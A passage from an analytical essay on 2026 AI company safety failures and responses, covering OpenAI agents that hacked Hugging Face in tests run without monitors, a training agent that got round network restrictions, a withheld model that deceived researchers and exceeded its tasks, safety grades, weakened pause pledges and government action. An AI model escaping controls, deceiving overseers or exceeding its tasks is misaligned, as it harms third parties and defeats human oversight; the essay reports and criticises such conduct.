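OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but it did not run this software on the hacking tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely its main training runs and the internal use of its leading models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company used its knowledge of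 the incident to make the monitors better at catching such behaviour.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but not the warnings in May and June, when overseers could most easily have prevented it. OpenAI admits a mistake in its public summary, where it writes that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it writes only that they "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, treats the difference as important, though it may be a slip in drafting.

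### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after discovering it, and announced a review (OpenAI, 2026) overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. It then put a two-week pause on its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over safety.

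OpenAI's safety framework may explain part of this restraint. It requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level, which it had concluded only the night before. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the pause to late July, so the Astra result can't have prompted it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is hard to reconcile with those dates.

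One of the new safeguards moved the burden of proof. When monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

On 20 September, soon after the new rule was introduced, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to the Chinese news report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and people began reviewing it three minutes later. The run reportedly continued for another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that an automatic shutdown system had failed. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, the run continued about five times as long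 as the rule allowed.

OpenAI described the September incident as less severe than the earlier ones and stopped all use of its most capable models while it fixed the gap. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were not enough. He also reports that the company had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Transluce, an outside research firm, reported signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this.

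A week after the escape, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company's own researchers had voiced the concerns. OpenAI acted in this case, but doing so cost it less than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new model to sell.

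By 23 October, OpenAI was resuming its most advanced training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline test environments and how the company uses its strongest models to search for ways out of them. High-reliability organisations learn from failure in this way, although OpenAI did so only after two escapes.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

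Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. After about five months in the post, the former head of the team, Dylan Scandinaro, took a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams. It called the latest change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

The new arrangement has advantages, since specialists who sit beside the engineers see problems sooner, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But in May and June, different groups at OpenAI had different pieces of the evidence and nobody put them together. Dividing the work by type of risk could make such a failure more likely, unless Jain's office has the staff and authority to combine what the specialists find.

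The Next Web proposes judging the change by whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. By that test, the record since August is mixed. OpenAI announced the September pause, but the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Safeguards switched off inside companies

Other companies besides OpenAI have also tested models without their usual protections. At a briefing in September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without the safeguards they use in public. He thought this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name any (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

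The companies' own statements support him. OpenAI said it intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without their public safety monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a hack by one of its models, which Meta traced to an outside testing company's misconfigured system.

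Companies have a good reason to turn off some safeguards during tests, because evaluators need to know whether a model could carry out an attack and can't find out if it refuses to try. This doesn't justify turning off the monitors, which can watch a test without changing the result. When OpenAI later gave the model its normal ChatGPT instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was already using these effective protections for customers but had left them out of the original test.

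### The AI Safety Index

The broadest outside assessment of these companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table gives some of their grades for the five companies that publish a safety framework.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
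|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The best grade in that column is a D+, and each of the three leading companies scored lower there than in any other column. The reviewers also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after broad internal use. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of it.

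The grades have serious limits. The institute relied mostly on public documents, so a company with good practices but poor publicity would score badly. It also had to assume companies' statements were true, and it admits that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might have given less weight to existential safety. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the message board, so the reviewers couldn't consider the year's most informative failure.

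### Whether the safety frameworks have become looser

The index has evidence relevant to Barkett and colleagues' proposed test of whether a company's rules respond to new safety information or loosen to match competitors. The table lists the main changes at the three leading companies since the start of 2025.

| Company and date | What changed | Direction | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. | Looser | The success of a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, in January |
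| OpenAI, May 2026 | A separate document explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements. | Little change | California's law, in force since January |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring becomes compulsory when its most capable models use tools in training and tests. The company promises to rewrite its framework. | Stricter | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra results |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, 2026 | A promise to pause on its own becomes a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors. Outsiders review its risk reports. | Looser on pausing, stricter on review | Stronger competition and approaching legal deadlines |
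| Google DeepMind, by June 2026 | The framework adds manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, but drops earlier commitments to pause. | Stricter on coverage, looser on pausing | Approaching legal deadlines |

The companies tightened their rules for testing and monitoring models, in OpenAI's case directly after an incident, but loosened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had also backed away from pausing, and one of them said that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also complained that the leading companies' danger thresholds still lack numbers. By Barkett and colleagues' standard, the companies are learning procedural lessons from accidents while competition weakens their largest commitments.

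A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a slowdown that bound everyone, but the institute notes that these proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to lift it. A company can also use a promise that depends on everyone else as an excuse never to act first. Even so, OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, which is stricter than its written commitments require.

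Five entries are too few to settle the question, and the test does not account for a third influence, upcoming laws. A company that adds a chapter because a statute requires it is neither learning nor normalising deviance. An analyst could correct for this by comparing changes the law required with changes it did not.

### What governments said and did

Governments became less willing to talk about AI risk in 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that that year's statement on AI by the G7 group of large democracies did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct that covered biological threats and self-replicating AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute a few months later.

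Kraus traces much of the change to the Trump administration, which suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing policy and wanted to beat China. But France had already begun to resist rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and its resistance fits the incentive view. It came after Mistral, a French AI company, had raised €105 million and one of its founders, a former minister, had lobbied for lighter rules.

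A new name is weak evidence that an overseer's concerns have changed. The British institute still tests models for dangerous abilities, and "security" arguably describes that work better than "safety" did. Kraus also lists exceptions, including 18 new California laws on AI and the institutes' continued cooperation on testing.

By mid-2026 the American government's actions were stricter than its language. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In both cases officials were worried about cyberattacks, a danger they already knew well. The interventions are therefore much weaker evidence of concern about an unprecedented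 catastrophe than of concern about cyberattacks.

President Donald Trump's remarks changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

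The administration has gone further than those remarks suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump created a task force on advanced AI in October, and that it has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three serious bills in Congress that would set up a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. One would require a licence before any release. Overriding stronger state laws was a common aim of earlier federal proposals, but none of these bills would do so.

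Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, European law has a gap at the testing stage, where the worst incidents of 2026 occurred.

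It is hard to tell how many lawmakers understand the danger. By one campaigner's count in mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed AI with general human abilities or the loss of control over AI. The count misses members who have been briefed but said nothing publicly, and it includes some who may have raised the subject only once. Surveying legislators privately about what they have heard and what they believe would help distinguish those who don't know about the danger from those who know but haven't spoken about it.

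### A verdict on each failure

The evidence is strongest for **under-concern**, at least about the danger that models pose before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both left monitors off during tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after agents had begun moving through its network. These were misjudgements about existing models, and they don't show that the companies underestimate the chance of human extinction. If the companies published how many similar tests they had run, and agents had escaped in only a handful of runs out of many millions, leaving some tests unmonitored would look like a more reasonable mistake.

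The evidence on **incentives** is mixed. Competition has weakened promises to pause, and OpenAI reorganised its work on catastrophic risk while preparing to sell shares. But OpenAI also stopped training twice and held back a finished model. Stronger evidence would come if a rival pulled clearly ahead while a company's best model was failing its safety tests. Releasing the model anyway would strongly support the incentive view, while delaying it for several months would count heavily against that view.

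**Normalisation** remains unproven. OpenAI's staff treated some early signs as routine, but the company tightened its rules after the attack, whereas NASA loosened its rules in response to the O-ring problems. The retreat from pausing looks more like deliberate bargaining with competitors than people growing used to a danger. Companies could make this easier to judge by recording how long it takes to stop a run after each serious alarm. If that time grew as incidents became more common, and reviewers accepted each delay as normal, Vaughan's theory would fit well.

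The charge of general **silence** about catastrophe is the least convincing, since employees raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and many others have spoken publicly. The more serious problem at OpenAI was that one team did not learn what another knew. That could get worse if the dismissal of three safety researchers in October has made their colleagues warier of outside evaluators. METR and the other assessors are best placed to find out, by comparing how freely staff answered their questions before and after the dismissals.
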